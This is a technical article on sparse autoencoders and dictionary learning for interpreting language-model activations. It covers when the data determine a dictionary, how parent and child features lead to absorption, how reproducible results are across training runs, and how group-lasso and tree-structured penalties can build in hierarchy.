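# Tree-structured and group sparsity priors for dictionaries of hierarchical features

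## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for one to be unique

Sparse dictionary learning methods write each item in a data set as a sum of a few elements, called atoms, from a large learned collection called the dictionary. Researchers have long applied these methods to images and sound. For example, Hillar and Sommer (2011) recount in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that fitting them to small patches of natural photographs produces atoms that look like short striped patterns. Since 2023, interpretability researchers have widely applied them to language models. Here the data items are activation vectors, each of which lists the numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one input. The researchers hope that each atom will match a feature, which is a property of inputs, such as "this text is about dogs", that has its own direction in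 the space of activation vectors.

Features often form hierarchies. A text about labradors is also about dogs, so the labrador feature occurs only where the dog feature does. The dog feature is the parent, the labrador feature is its child, and a poodle feature would be the labrador feature's sibling. Ordinary dictionary learning is flat, meaning that it does not model these relationships. A prior is an assumption, separate from the data, about which solutions to prefer, and group-sparse and tree-structured priors build in the hierarchy. Such a prior may help find a dictionary that the data already determine, or it may choose one of many that fit equally well. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when data determine a flat dictionary.

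### The model and the autoencoder

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The dictionary is a matrix D whose m columns are the atoms, and the model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the code z is a list of non-negative weights, nearly all of them zero. The support of the code is the set of atoms with non-zero weight. Usually m is much larger than n (between five and about forty times larger in the experiments below), so without the demand for sparsity the equation would have endlessly many solutions.

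Finding the sparsest code for a given x means searching over supports, which is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with one fast pass through a small network. Its encoder computes z = σ(W(x − b)), where W is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder returns the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b. Each unit of the trained network, with its decoder direction and its activations, is called a latent.

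The two most important versions are L1 and top-k. In the L1 version, σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights. Training also holds the atoms at length 1, because otherwise it could lower the penalty without changing x̂ by making the atoms longer and the weights smaller. The penalty also shrinks weights that should stay large. The top-k version has no penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest, so the number of non-zero weights, the L0, is at most k.

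### Three questions of uniqueness

Reordering the atoms, or lengthening one and shrinking its weights to match, gives an equivalent dictionary, so uniqueness always means uniqueness up to such changes. The term covers three separate questions: whether x has only one sparse code for a given dictionary, whether only one dictionary fits the data, and whether a given dictionary admits only one tree over its atoms.

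A code z with at most k non-zero weights is the only such code for Dz if every linear dependence among the atoms of D involves more than 2k of them. To see why, suppose z′ also has at most k non-zero weights and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so it must be zero. The smallest number of linearly dependent atoms is the spark of the dictionary, and the requirement that it exceed 2k is the spark condition. Donoho and Elad (2003) studied the search for the sparsest code in a general dictionary in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, and *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) showed that every code that is unique by the spark condition is also stable under noise. When 2k is no larger than n, almost every matrix satisfies the condition, but checking a particular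 one is computationally intractable in general, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*.

A dictionary that violates this condition is easy to construct. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) puts four atoms in one plane, so that two different pairs of atoms can each reproduce any point in that plane. Two autoencoders could agree on every atom in this dictionary and still assign different codes to the same input.

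Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave conditions under which the data also determine the dictionary. As Hillar and Sommer restate them, the conditions are that D satisfies the spark condition, every code has exactly k non-zero weights, at least k + 1 codes occur on each possible support of k atoms, and the codes show no accidental alignments. The result only rules out alternative dictionaries that meet the same requirements. Hillar and Sommer removed this restriction, but their result needs more data.

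The argument starts with one support S that has very many data points on it. These points fill out the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the atoms in S. A rival dictionary of m atoms has only "m choose k" supports, so with enough points at least k of them must share a rival support, and the atoms in that support must span the same subspace. Repeating this for every S matches the subspaces of the two dictionaries one to one. A combinatorial lemma then extends this match to the atoms. Roughly, the subspaces that contain an atom intersect in the line through it, so if the two dictionaries have the same subspaces, they also have the same lines.

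This guarantee is unusable in practice, because a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 64 active at a time has some 10¹⁸⁰ possible supports. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that far fewer supports can suffice if every atom occurs in equally many supports and the supports that contain a given atom have only that atom in common (the *singleton intersection property*). For example, if 100 atoms are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid and the supports are the rows and columns, each atom is the only one shared by its row and column, so twenty supports are enough. Their theorem also covers noise, with an error in the atoms at most proportional to the noise. It still requires an astronomical number of data points on each support, so it is useful for showing which combinations of atoms have to occur.

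A hierarchy rules out those combinations. Let a be the direction of the parent and b the direction that the child adds, perpendicular to a, both of length 1. Let every input be either a, for a dog that is not a labrador, or a + b, for a labrador. The condition of Aharon and colleagues fails because some supports are missing. The weaker condition of Garfinkle and Hillar fails too, because every support that contains b also contains a. The subspaces spanned by supports that contain b therefore intersect in the whole plane of a and b instead of a line. The data determine that plane, and they determine a, because the parent also occurs alone. They do not determine the second atom within the plane. Requiring non-negative weights excludes some directions but leaves a continuous range of others. More data of the same kind would not help, since no input can be a labrador without being a dog.

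The flat theorems do not address the tree. Given exact codes, one could infer a tree by looking for atoms that are active whenever some other atom is, but the result depends on the dictionary, even among dictionaries that fit the data perfectly. If the second atom points along a + b instead of b, a labrador input needs only that atom. The dog atom stays off, so the two atoms are never active together and there is no hierarchy in the codes.

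### What trained autoencoders recover

The uniqueness theorems concern any exact sparse factorisation of the data. An SAE may not find one, because it learns its dictionary by gradient descent on a loss with many local optima, and its encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised case in which the true features are independent, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. For certain regular arrangements of the feature directions, it derives a closed-form optimum, which can return the wrong activations. In one example, three features with values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the last two point in exactly opposite directions. These two nearly cancel, so the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No encoder could do better, because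 the input vector contains only the difference between the last two values.

If no two feature directions have a positive inner product and the autoencoder has as many latents as there are features, recovery is exact and the optimum is unique in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every active input has a single active feature. A child feature cannot reach this limit, however rare it is, because it is active only when its parent is. Its inputs therefore have at least two active features, and the assumption that features are independent also fails.

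The true features of a real network are unknown, but one can train the same autoencoder twice and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Their top-k SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (word pieces) in the same order; only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired the latents of the two runs one to one to make their directions as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents of any one run had no counterpart in the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents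 on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the shared portion was 30%.

Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1), but the latent matched to it in the other run was almost unrelated. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training raised it. Paulo and Belrose doubted that the main reason latents were unshared was absorption, in which a child's latent encodes the parent feature in place of the parent's own latent. Absorption's trends with k and training time are the opposite of those for unshared latents. They also found no absorption in their SAEs, but cautioned that the existing test was not designed for feedforward layers.

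Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agreed with one another considerably more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder direction (cosine at least 0.7) reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table gives their results at roughly equal sparsity. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once and, despite its name, does not arrange latents into parents and children.

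| SAE type | Average L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 autoencoders are the most reproducible and the least accurate. Their agreement is weak evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because a penalty that always favours one of several equally good dictionaries would produce the same agreement.

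Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of one run spanned much the same subspace as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a common plane. Training recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but each of the 20 in about a quarter of runs. This resembles the parent-and-child case, where the data also determine a plane but not the atoms within it, although the artificial features had no hierarchy. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

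Nelson and colleagues tried to remove the instability. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data yield nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is weaker than saying that the data alone determine the dictionary and codes, because it also depends on the training procedure. They proved that it holds when the reconstruction error is small, the codes vary enough, and the atoms in any two observed supports are together close to perpendicular. They also assume that, for each atom, two independent inputs sometimes share that atom and no other, and that no two atoms always occur together. If a is the atom for dog and b is the atom for labrador, this assumption fails, because any two inputs that share b also share a. The assumption therefore excludes the dictionary that shows the hierarchy but allows one that hides it by using a + b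 as the second atom.

They make three practical changes to the top-k SAE. The code can contain negative weights, and the k largest in absolute value are kept. An extra loss term pushes atoms that are active together towards being perpendicular, and the encoder refines its code over five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the full method raised the average similarity of matched atoms between runs from 0.606 to 0.999, and the overlap of the supports (shared active latents divided by all active latents) from 0.113 to 0.997. But they drew the codes for this data at random, so one atom being active never implied that another was.

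On layer 12 of Pythia 160M, allowing negative weights raised the overlap of supports from 0.398 to 0.631, the highest overlap on that layer. Adding the loss term lowered it to 0.526, and the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.375, below the plain top-k SAE, even though that version had the smallest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle. When features imply one another, even perfect optimisation would not be enough to single out one dictionary, because several have the same error.

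Selecting among those requires a criterion besides reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the common training objective as reconstruction error plus λΩ(z), where Ω is any penalty on the code. There are four ways to impose a hierarchy. The penalty Ω can treat related atoms as a group. A constraint on the allowed supports can let a child's atom be active only together with its parent's. A probability model can make the child's chance of being on depend on the parent. Or one can change the autoencoder's training loss or architecture, for instance by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones or by letting a parent latent gate its children.

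## Why a parent and its child can be written in many ways

In the dog and labrador example, the data leave the second atom undetermined within the plane of a and b. A single number labels the candidates for that atom. Let an input have weight z_p on the parent direction a and weight z_c on the child direction b, where z_c is zero unless z_p is positive. For any number t,

z_p a + z_c b = (z_p + t z_c) a + z_c (b − ta).

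Multiplying out the right-hand side gives t z_c a twice with opposite signs, so the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is also a sum of two atoms, but the child atom is now b − ta, and the parent's weight has changed by t z_c to compensate. The number t is called the shift, and every value of t reconstructs every input exactly.

In the example, a dog that is not a labrador has the code (1, 0) for every t. A labrador has parent weight 1 + t and child weight 1. At t = 0 the atoms are the original directions. At t = −0.5 the child atom is b + 0.5a and the parent's weight on labradors is 0.5. For any t above −1, the dog atom is on for every dog and the labrador atom is on for every labrador, so the supports do not change. At t = −1 the parent's weight on labradors reaches zero and the child atom becomes a + b, which is feature absorption. Below −1 the parent's weight would be negative,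 which a non-negative code does not allow.

We cannot tell from the inputs that t = 0 is the true version. On labradors, a network that kept the dog direction at full strength and added b would produce exactly the same activation vectors as one that halved the dog direction and added b + 0.5a. Choosing t = 0 requires a further assumption, called conditional orthogonality, that a child's own direction is perpendicular to its parent's.

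Variation in strength narrows the choice of t a little. The parent's weight z_p + t z_c must be non-negative on every input, so t cannot go below minus the smallest ratio z_p/z_c in the data. If that smallest ratio comes from a labrador text with parent strength 0.3 and child strength 1, exact reconstruction is possible for every t ≥ −0.3.

The encoder of an SAE does not determine t either, because an ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the code for any t. An encoder row a + tb returns 1 on the input a and 1 + t on the input a + b, and a row b returns 0 and 1 on these inputs.

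### What each version costs

If reconstruction is indifferent, the sparsity penalty decides. The vector b − ta has length √(1 + t²), so scaling it down to the usual length of 1 scales its weight up to √(1 + t²). On a labrador input the L1 cost is therefore

(1 + t) + √(1 + t²).

On a dog that is not a labrador the cost is 1 for every t.

| Shift t | Child atom before scaling | Parent weight on a labrador | Child weight on a labrador | L0 | L1 |
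|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b − a | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 3.41 |
| 0 | b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | b + 0.5a | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.62 |
| −0.9 | b + 0.9a | 0.1 | 1.35 | 2 | 1.45 |
| −1 | b + a | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both penalties are lowest at absorption, where t = −1, but only L1 pushes t towards it from other values. L0 is 2 for every t above −1 and drops to 1 at t = −1, so it doesn't favour t = 0 over t = −0.9 or t = 5. L1 falls steadily as t decreases, so gradient descent on an L1 penalty moves t towards −1 from any starting point. At t = −1 the L1 penalty equals the length of the input vector, √2. No code over unit-length atoms with non-negative weights can have a lower L1 penalty, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.

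In a top-k SAE, the limit on active latents has a similar effect on inputs with more than k active features. Absorption frees one of the k places for another atom, which can reduce the reconstruction error. This pressure is weak when k is large. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that very large flat SAEs can recover the activation patterns of both parents and children.

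A hierarchy constraint, which forbids a child atom without its parent, excludes only t = −1. Under L0 all the other values remain tied, and under L1 there is no best value, because the penalty keeps falling as t approaches −1. At t = −0.99 the constraint holds and the L1 penalty is 1.417, but the parent's weight on a labrador is only 0.01, so the parent is in the support but contributes almost nothing. To keep t near 0, a prior has to change the penalty on the parent's weight, as tree-structured norms do, or restrict the directions of the atoms.

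### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and gave the first systematic evidence for it. Their proof uses the same family of dictionaries, with δ = −t between 0 and 1. They let the child atom grow longer as δ increases, so the L1 penalty on a child input is 2 − δ, which falls to 1 at full absorption. With atoms of length 1, full absorption reduces the penalty by 0.59 instead of 1, but the conclusion is the same.

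They first trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the autoencoder learned the t = −1 case, in which the latent for feature 0 did not fire on inputs that contained feature 1, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 was the sum of the two features.

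Varying the strength of the parent feature produced an intermediate result called partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 and the child latent's was 1.27. The parent latent's activation fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. These numbers fit a shift of about −0.78, because subtracting 0.78 from each parent strength gives 0.22, 0.12 and a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. A shift of −1 would have reduced the L1 penalty more but reconstructed the weak-parent inputs worse. Absorption also occurred when 5% of the child feature's occurrences came without the parent. In that case, the parent latent's activation on inputs with both features was 0.67, a shift of about −0.33.

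To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a parent feature whose presence they could check for every input, so they used spelling. The feature "starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*", since the word never occurs without its first letter. They gave the model prompts that list words with their first letters and end on a new word, then trained a probe (a linear classifier) for each of the 26 letters on the activation vectors at the new words. Most experiments used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with the published Gemma Scope autoencoders of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained their own autoencoders on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

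For each letter, one latent or at most a few clearly lined up with the probe, but no autoencoder classified first letters as well as the probes did. In one autoencoder at layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to track "starts with S" and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It did not fire on "short", but latent 1085 fired on variants of that word. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is evidence that the model uses the missing parent direction,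 which a count of silent latents alone could not provide.

A parent latent can also be inactive because of feature splitting, which is harmless. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a smaller one. For example, one Gemma Scope autoencoder had a latent for words that start with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Together they cover the parent, and a reader can find both. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever adding one more latent to a classifier raised its F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for words on which every latent in the split was off although a probe recognised the letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the spelling had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number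 of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

The absorption rate rose with the width of the dictionary and with sparsity, and it showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every one of the several hundred autoencoders they tested, including the top-k ones. The measure probably understates the effect, since it misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another position in the text. First letters are an unusual kind of parent, so the rates may not carry over to a feature such as "dog".

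*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies an adapted version of the test to GPT-2. This version separates full absorption, where the main latents are off and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the parent direction, from fractional absorption, where the main latents supply too little of that direction. In the running example, full absorption is t = −1, and fractional absorption also includes values between −1 and 0.

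### A condition that nested features fail

The loss calculation compares dictionaries along one line. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived a condition that every local optimum of L1 dictionary learning must satisfy, whatever process generated the data. He assumes non-negative codes and atoms of length 1, and leaves out the encoder, so each input gets its best possible code.

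A latent's normalised value on an input is its weight divided by its average weight over all inputs, minus 1. This value is −1 when the latent is off and positive when its weight is above average. For any chosen latent, the normalised codes of the inputs on which it is off form a set of points. The convex hull of this set contains all weighted averages of the points. Dorrell's condition is that the vector of cosines between the chosen latent's atom and all the atoms, with signs reversed, must lie in this hull. For a single pair of latents, the negative of the cosine between their atoms must lie between the smallest and largest normalised values that one takes while the other is off.

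Suppose that 75% of inputs contain no dog, 20% contain a dog that is not a labrador, and 5% contain a labrador. At t = 0 the dog latent is off only on inputs without dogs. The labrador latent is also off on those inputs, so its normalised value there is always −1. The condition therefore requires a cosine of exactly 1, but the actual cosine is 0. The condition also fails at every other t above −1, because the supports are the same and the cosine is below 1. At t = −1 the dog latent is also off on labradors, where the labrador latent's normalised value is 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. The cosine between a and a + b is 0.71, and the condition holds because −0.71 lies between −1 and 19. It also holds with the latents exchanged, where the range is −1 to 4.

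The identity at the start of the section explains why. If the labrador latent is never on while the dog latent is off, one can subtract a small multiple of the labrador activations from the dog activations without making any of them negative, and tilt the labrador atom towards a to compensate. This lowers t slightly and reduces the L1 cost. Non-negativity blocks the move only when the dog latent is zero on some labrador inputs. However, if the parent is sometimes much weaker than the child, t can fall only a little.

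Dorrell treats splitting and absorption as two ways to reach the same result. Splitting replaces "dog" with mutually exclusive latents for the breeds. Absorption does the same but keeps one latent for all other dogs. With enough latents, there is always an optimal dictionary that gives every data point an atom along its own direction, because L1 cannot fall below the length of the input. In a narrow dictionary with a dog atom but no labrador atom, the optimal dog atom tilts towards b, even though b is perpendicular to a.

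Dorrell checked the condition on a standard L1 autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text from the training distribution, he found no violations among the some 14 million pairs formed by about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, and none in the larger sets of up to 100 latents that he sampled. Violations appeared when he applied the autoencoder to other layers, and grew more numerous with distance from layer 8. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Many violations were hierarchical. On French text, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active on every input that activated a latent for "as" or "like".

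This agrees with the theory, but the test on pairs is easy to pass. Two perpendicular atoms pass if, on a single input, the supposed parent is off and the supposed child reaches its overall average, which is tiny for a latent that is rarely on. A parent latent that is wrongly off on a few inputs would therefore pass. The violations on distant data show that the test can detect nested latents. The result rules out only strict parent-child pairs among the latents on the training distribution, and L1 training would remove such pairs whether or not the network's own features form a hierarchy.

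### When the children disappear instead

In the labrador example, the autoencoder has enough latents and little reason to leave a reconstruction error. With a stronger sparsity penalty, dropping the child may give a lower loss. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, computed when this happens for a family of siblings. The parent direction v and the siblings' individual directions r₁, r₂ and so on are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Each child contributes v + αr_i when active, where α sets how distinct the children are. An input with k active children is therefore kv plus α times the sum of their individual directions.

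Under an L0 penalty λ per active atom, a dictionary with one atom for each child reconstructs this input exactly at a cost of λk. A dictionary with the single atom v pays λ once and leaves an error of α²k. The two costs are equal at

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three active children, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. Above it, the single parent atom has a lower penalty. The threshold is 0.5 with two active children and approaches α² = 0.25 as the number of active children grows. With one active child, the parent atom never has a lower penalty.

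Zhang and colleagues call the outcome above the threshold "absorption", nearly the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' use of the term. In *HiPACE* the children collapse into a shared parent direction, whereas in the spelling experiments the parent latent does not fire because a child latent already contains the parent direction. The child atoms v + αr_i in *HiPACE* also contain the parent direction, as the child atom does at t = −1. A dictionary of v and the separate directions r_i, which corresponds to t = 0, would need k + 1 active atoms for the same exact reconstruction, so it never has the lowest loss of the three.

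The evidence for the threshold is mixed. A numerical check on 30 combinations of family size and α agreed with the formula to within about 5%, but it compared the two dictionaries' objective values directly, so it tested little beyond the algebra. Top-k autoencoders trained on the same kind of data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent atom alongside individual child directions.

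On Pythia 160M, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better the dictionary matched the parent direction than the child directions, for families of nouns such as fruits. On held-out families, this gap fell as the estimated threshold rose, with rank correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. The correlations control for family size, so the remaining variation in the threshold comes essentially from α². Dictionaries therefore favoured the parent direction less when the children differed more, which one might expect without the formula. Their preregistered test, which used the most active latent on each input, gave a correlation of +0.41 where the theory predicted a negative one. They attributed this to a confound with family size and developed the family-level measure afterwards.

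### Whether training reaches the optimum

All of these arguments describe the best dictionary, but training may stop at a different one. For two nested features and exact codes, Lionel Levine proves in a research agenda that the best dictionary has one atom on the parent and one on the normalised sum of parent and child (t = −1). The agenda also proposes an experiment to test whether autoencoders with many features behave in the same way, which Plascencia (2026) ran in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*.

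The artificial data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Plascencia arranged them in 128 pairs and nested a chosen fraction of the pairs, so that the child could be active only with its parent. An unnested feature was active on one input in 32. He trained L1 autoencoders with 128, 256 or 512 latents at five penalty strengths. A run counted as a recovery if every feature had its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and as a merge if any atom was close to a combination of two features.

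Neither outcome occurred in any run. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on the full data set at each step, covering ten of the 165 settings, and another 3,300 with ordinary small batches, covering all 165. A third of the 3,300 had only 128 latents, too few for recovery. In the 200 full-data runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and the typical feature's closest atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, doubling the training time raised the typical similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the number of latents helped more, but even then fewer than 4% of features had an atom of their own.

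The autoencoders failed about as badly when no features were nested, so hierarchy did not cause the failure. Crowding is a more likely cause, because even without nesting, about eight features are active at once in 64 dimensions, and their directions overlap. In Chanin and colleagues' small experiment, the four features were perpendicular, and training did reach t = −1. Plascencia tested only the plain L1 autoencoder on one random set of directions, and nested children were much rarer than other features, so the effects of nesting and frequency can't be separated. Within those limits, the result means that the shift t describes a trained dictionary only if its atoms line up with the features' planes, and that low reconstruction error is not evidence that they do.

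## Group penalties and when they find the right groups

The L1 penalty penalizes each atom separately, which is why it falls when the child atom absorbs the parent's direction. Group penalties penalize a set of atoms together. Statisticians developed them for regression, which approximates a response y by Xw, where X is a known matrix called the design and w is an unknown vector of coefficients. Finding the code of an activation vector with a fixed dictionary is the same problem, with the activation vector as y, the dictionary as X and the code as w. Regression with an L1 penalty is called the lasso.

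Yuan and Lin proposed the group lasso in 2006. It divides the coefficients into blocks that do not overlap. In the form that Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011) give in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, the penalty is

λ(d₁‖w₁‖ + d₂‖w₂‖ + …),

where w_g is the part of w in block g, ‖w_g‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of squares) and d_g is a positive weight. Yuan and Lin set d_g to the square root of the block's size. With one coefficient per block, the penalty is the ordinary L1 penalty.

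If the columns of X are perpendicular and of length 1, each block has its own small problem. Let u_g be the block's coefficients without any penalty. The penalised solution minimises ½‖u_g − w_g‖² + λd_g‖w_g‖, which gives

w_g = (1 − λd_g/‖u_g‖) u_g if ‖u_g‖ > λd_g, and w_g = 0 otherwise.

Moving w_g a small distance from zero reduces the error by at most ‖u_g‖ per unit of length and raises the penalty by λd_g per unit. If ‖u_g‖ is smaller than λd_g, no move lowers the sum of error and penalty, so the whole block stays at zero.

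For example, with λ = 2 and two coefficients per block, the threshold λd_g is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. Suppose the unpenalised blocks are (4.8, 1.4) and (2.4, 0.7), which have lengths 5 and 2.5. The group lasso multiplies the first block by 0.43, giving (2.08, 0.61), and sets the second to (0, 0). The lasso with the same λ subtracts 2 from each coefficient, stopping at zero, and gives (2.8, 0) and (0.4, 0). It keeps the larger coefficient of each block, while the group lasso keeps all of the first block and none of the second.

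If the dog atom and the labrador atom are in one block with weight 1, and the dog atom is held at a, the penalty on a labrador input is √((1 + t)² + 1 + t²). This is lowest at t = −0.5, halfway to absorption, where it equals 1.22, compared with 1.41 at both t = 0 and t = −1. The block penalty does not distinguish the parent from the child. It is the same for all perpendicular pairs, because turning both atoms by the same angle from a and b leaves the length of every code unchanged. Turning the dog atom away from b by up to 45 degrees, and the labrador atom with it, also keeps all the weights non-negative. At 45 degrees the second atom is (a + b)/√2, and every dog that is not a labrador activates both atoms equally.

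### Blocks that overlap

A hierarchy needs overlapping groups, because the dog atom belongs in one group with the labrador atom and in another with the poodle atom. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of labrador, dog and poodle, and let the groups be {labrador, dog} and {dog, poodle}. The group lasso can be extended to this case in two ways, which *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, a 2011 review, calls "essentially complementary".

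The plain version keeps the formula and adds up the lengths of the overlapping groups:

√(w₁² + w₂²) + √(w₂² + w₃²).

The penalty sets whole groups to zero, so an atom is off if any group containing it is zero. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, proved that the zeros of a solution almost surely form a union of groups if it has fewer than k non-zero coefficients, where k is one less than the spark of the design, so that any k columns are linearly independent. For example, zeroing only the group {labrador, dog} leaves the poodle atom active without its parent, dog.

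Jacob, Obozinski and Vert proposed the other version, the latent group lasso, in 2009. It writes w as a sum of pieces, one for each group, and each piece is zero outside its group. The penalty is the smallest total length of the pieces over all such splits. A group whose piece is zero drops out, but its atoms can stay on through other groups, so the support is typically a union of groups. For the dog example, Obozinski and colleagues derive the closed form

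√(w₂² + (|w₁| + |w₃|)²).

The table compares the two penalties for codes in which every active atom has weight 1. A support is typical if the penalty tends to produce it exactly.

| Active atoms | Plain cost | Latent cost | Typical for plain? | Typical for latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labrador | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| dog | 2 | 1 | no | no |
| labrador, dog | 2.41 | 1.41 | no | yes |
| labrador, poodle | 2 | 2 | no | no |
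| labrador, dog, poodle | 2.83 | 2.24 | yes | yes |

In three dimensions, the vectors with plain penalty at most 1 form a pillow with four corners, at ±1 on the labrador and poodle axes. Those with latent penalty at most 1 form the convex hull of two discs, one in the labrador–dog plane and one in the dog–poodle plane. Solutions tend to lie at the corners of the pillow or on the rims of the discs, which correspond to the supports in the table.

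With these groups, the plain penalty reverses the hierarchy, because the shared parent is the most heavily penalized atom. On a labrador input, this penalty increases with t for all t > −1, so minimizing it gives full absorption. The latent penalty on the labrador input equals the single-block penalty above, and it is again minimized at t = −0.5 if the dog atom stays at a.

The plain version can express a hierarchy if the groups are chosen differently. Jenatton and colleagues show how to find the smallest set of groups that produces the desired supports, provided that the intersection of any two allowed supports is also allowed. The supports of a tree meet this requirement. For example, {dog, labrador} and {dog, poodle} intersect in {dog}. Each group then consists of an atom and all its descendants, which gives the tree-structured norms. A similar construction covers graphs in which an atom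 has several parents.

The latent version lacks only the support {dog}, and adding {dog} as a third group fixes this. The new group needs a smaller weight than {labrador, dog}. Obozinski and colleagues prove that a group is redundant if another group contains it and has an equal or smaller weight. They also prove that for some collections of groups, no choice of weights makes every union of groups recoverable as a support.

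The weight s of the {dog} group also affects the best shift t. If the other groups have weight 1 and the dog atom stays at a, the penalty on a labrador input is lowest at t = −0.5 for every s above about 0.41. Below that value, the best shift is −s/√(1 − 2s²), which is −0.33 for s = 0.3 and −0.10 for s = 0.1. As s approaches 0, so does the best shift. All of these dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so the choice among them depends on s.

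### One vector, several splits

The latent penalty has its own ambiguity, because it does not always determine which groups are active. If an input activates labrador with weight 1, dog with 2 and poodle with 3, the best split is unique. It divides the dog weight in proportion to the children's weights, giving 0.5 to the labrador group and 1.5 to the poodle group. But if only the dog atom is active, any division of its weight between the two groups gives the same penalty, so the same code can be attributed to either group or to both.

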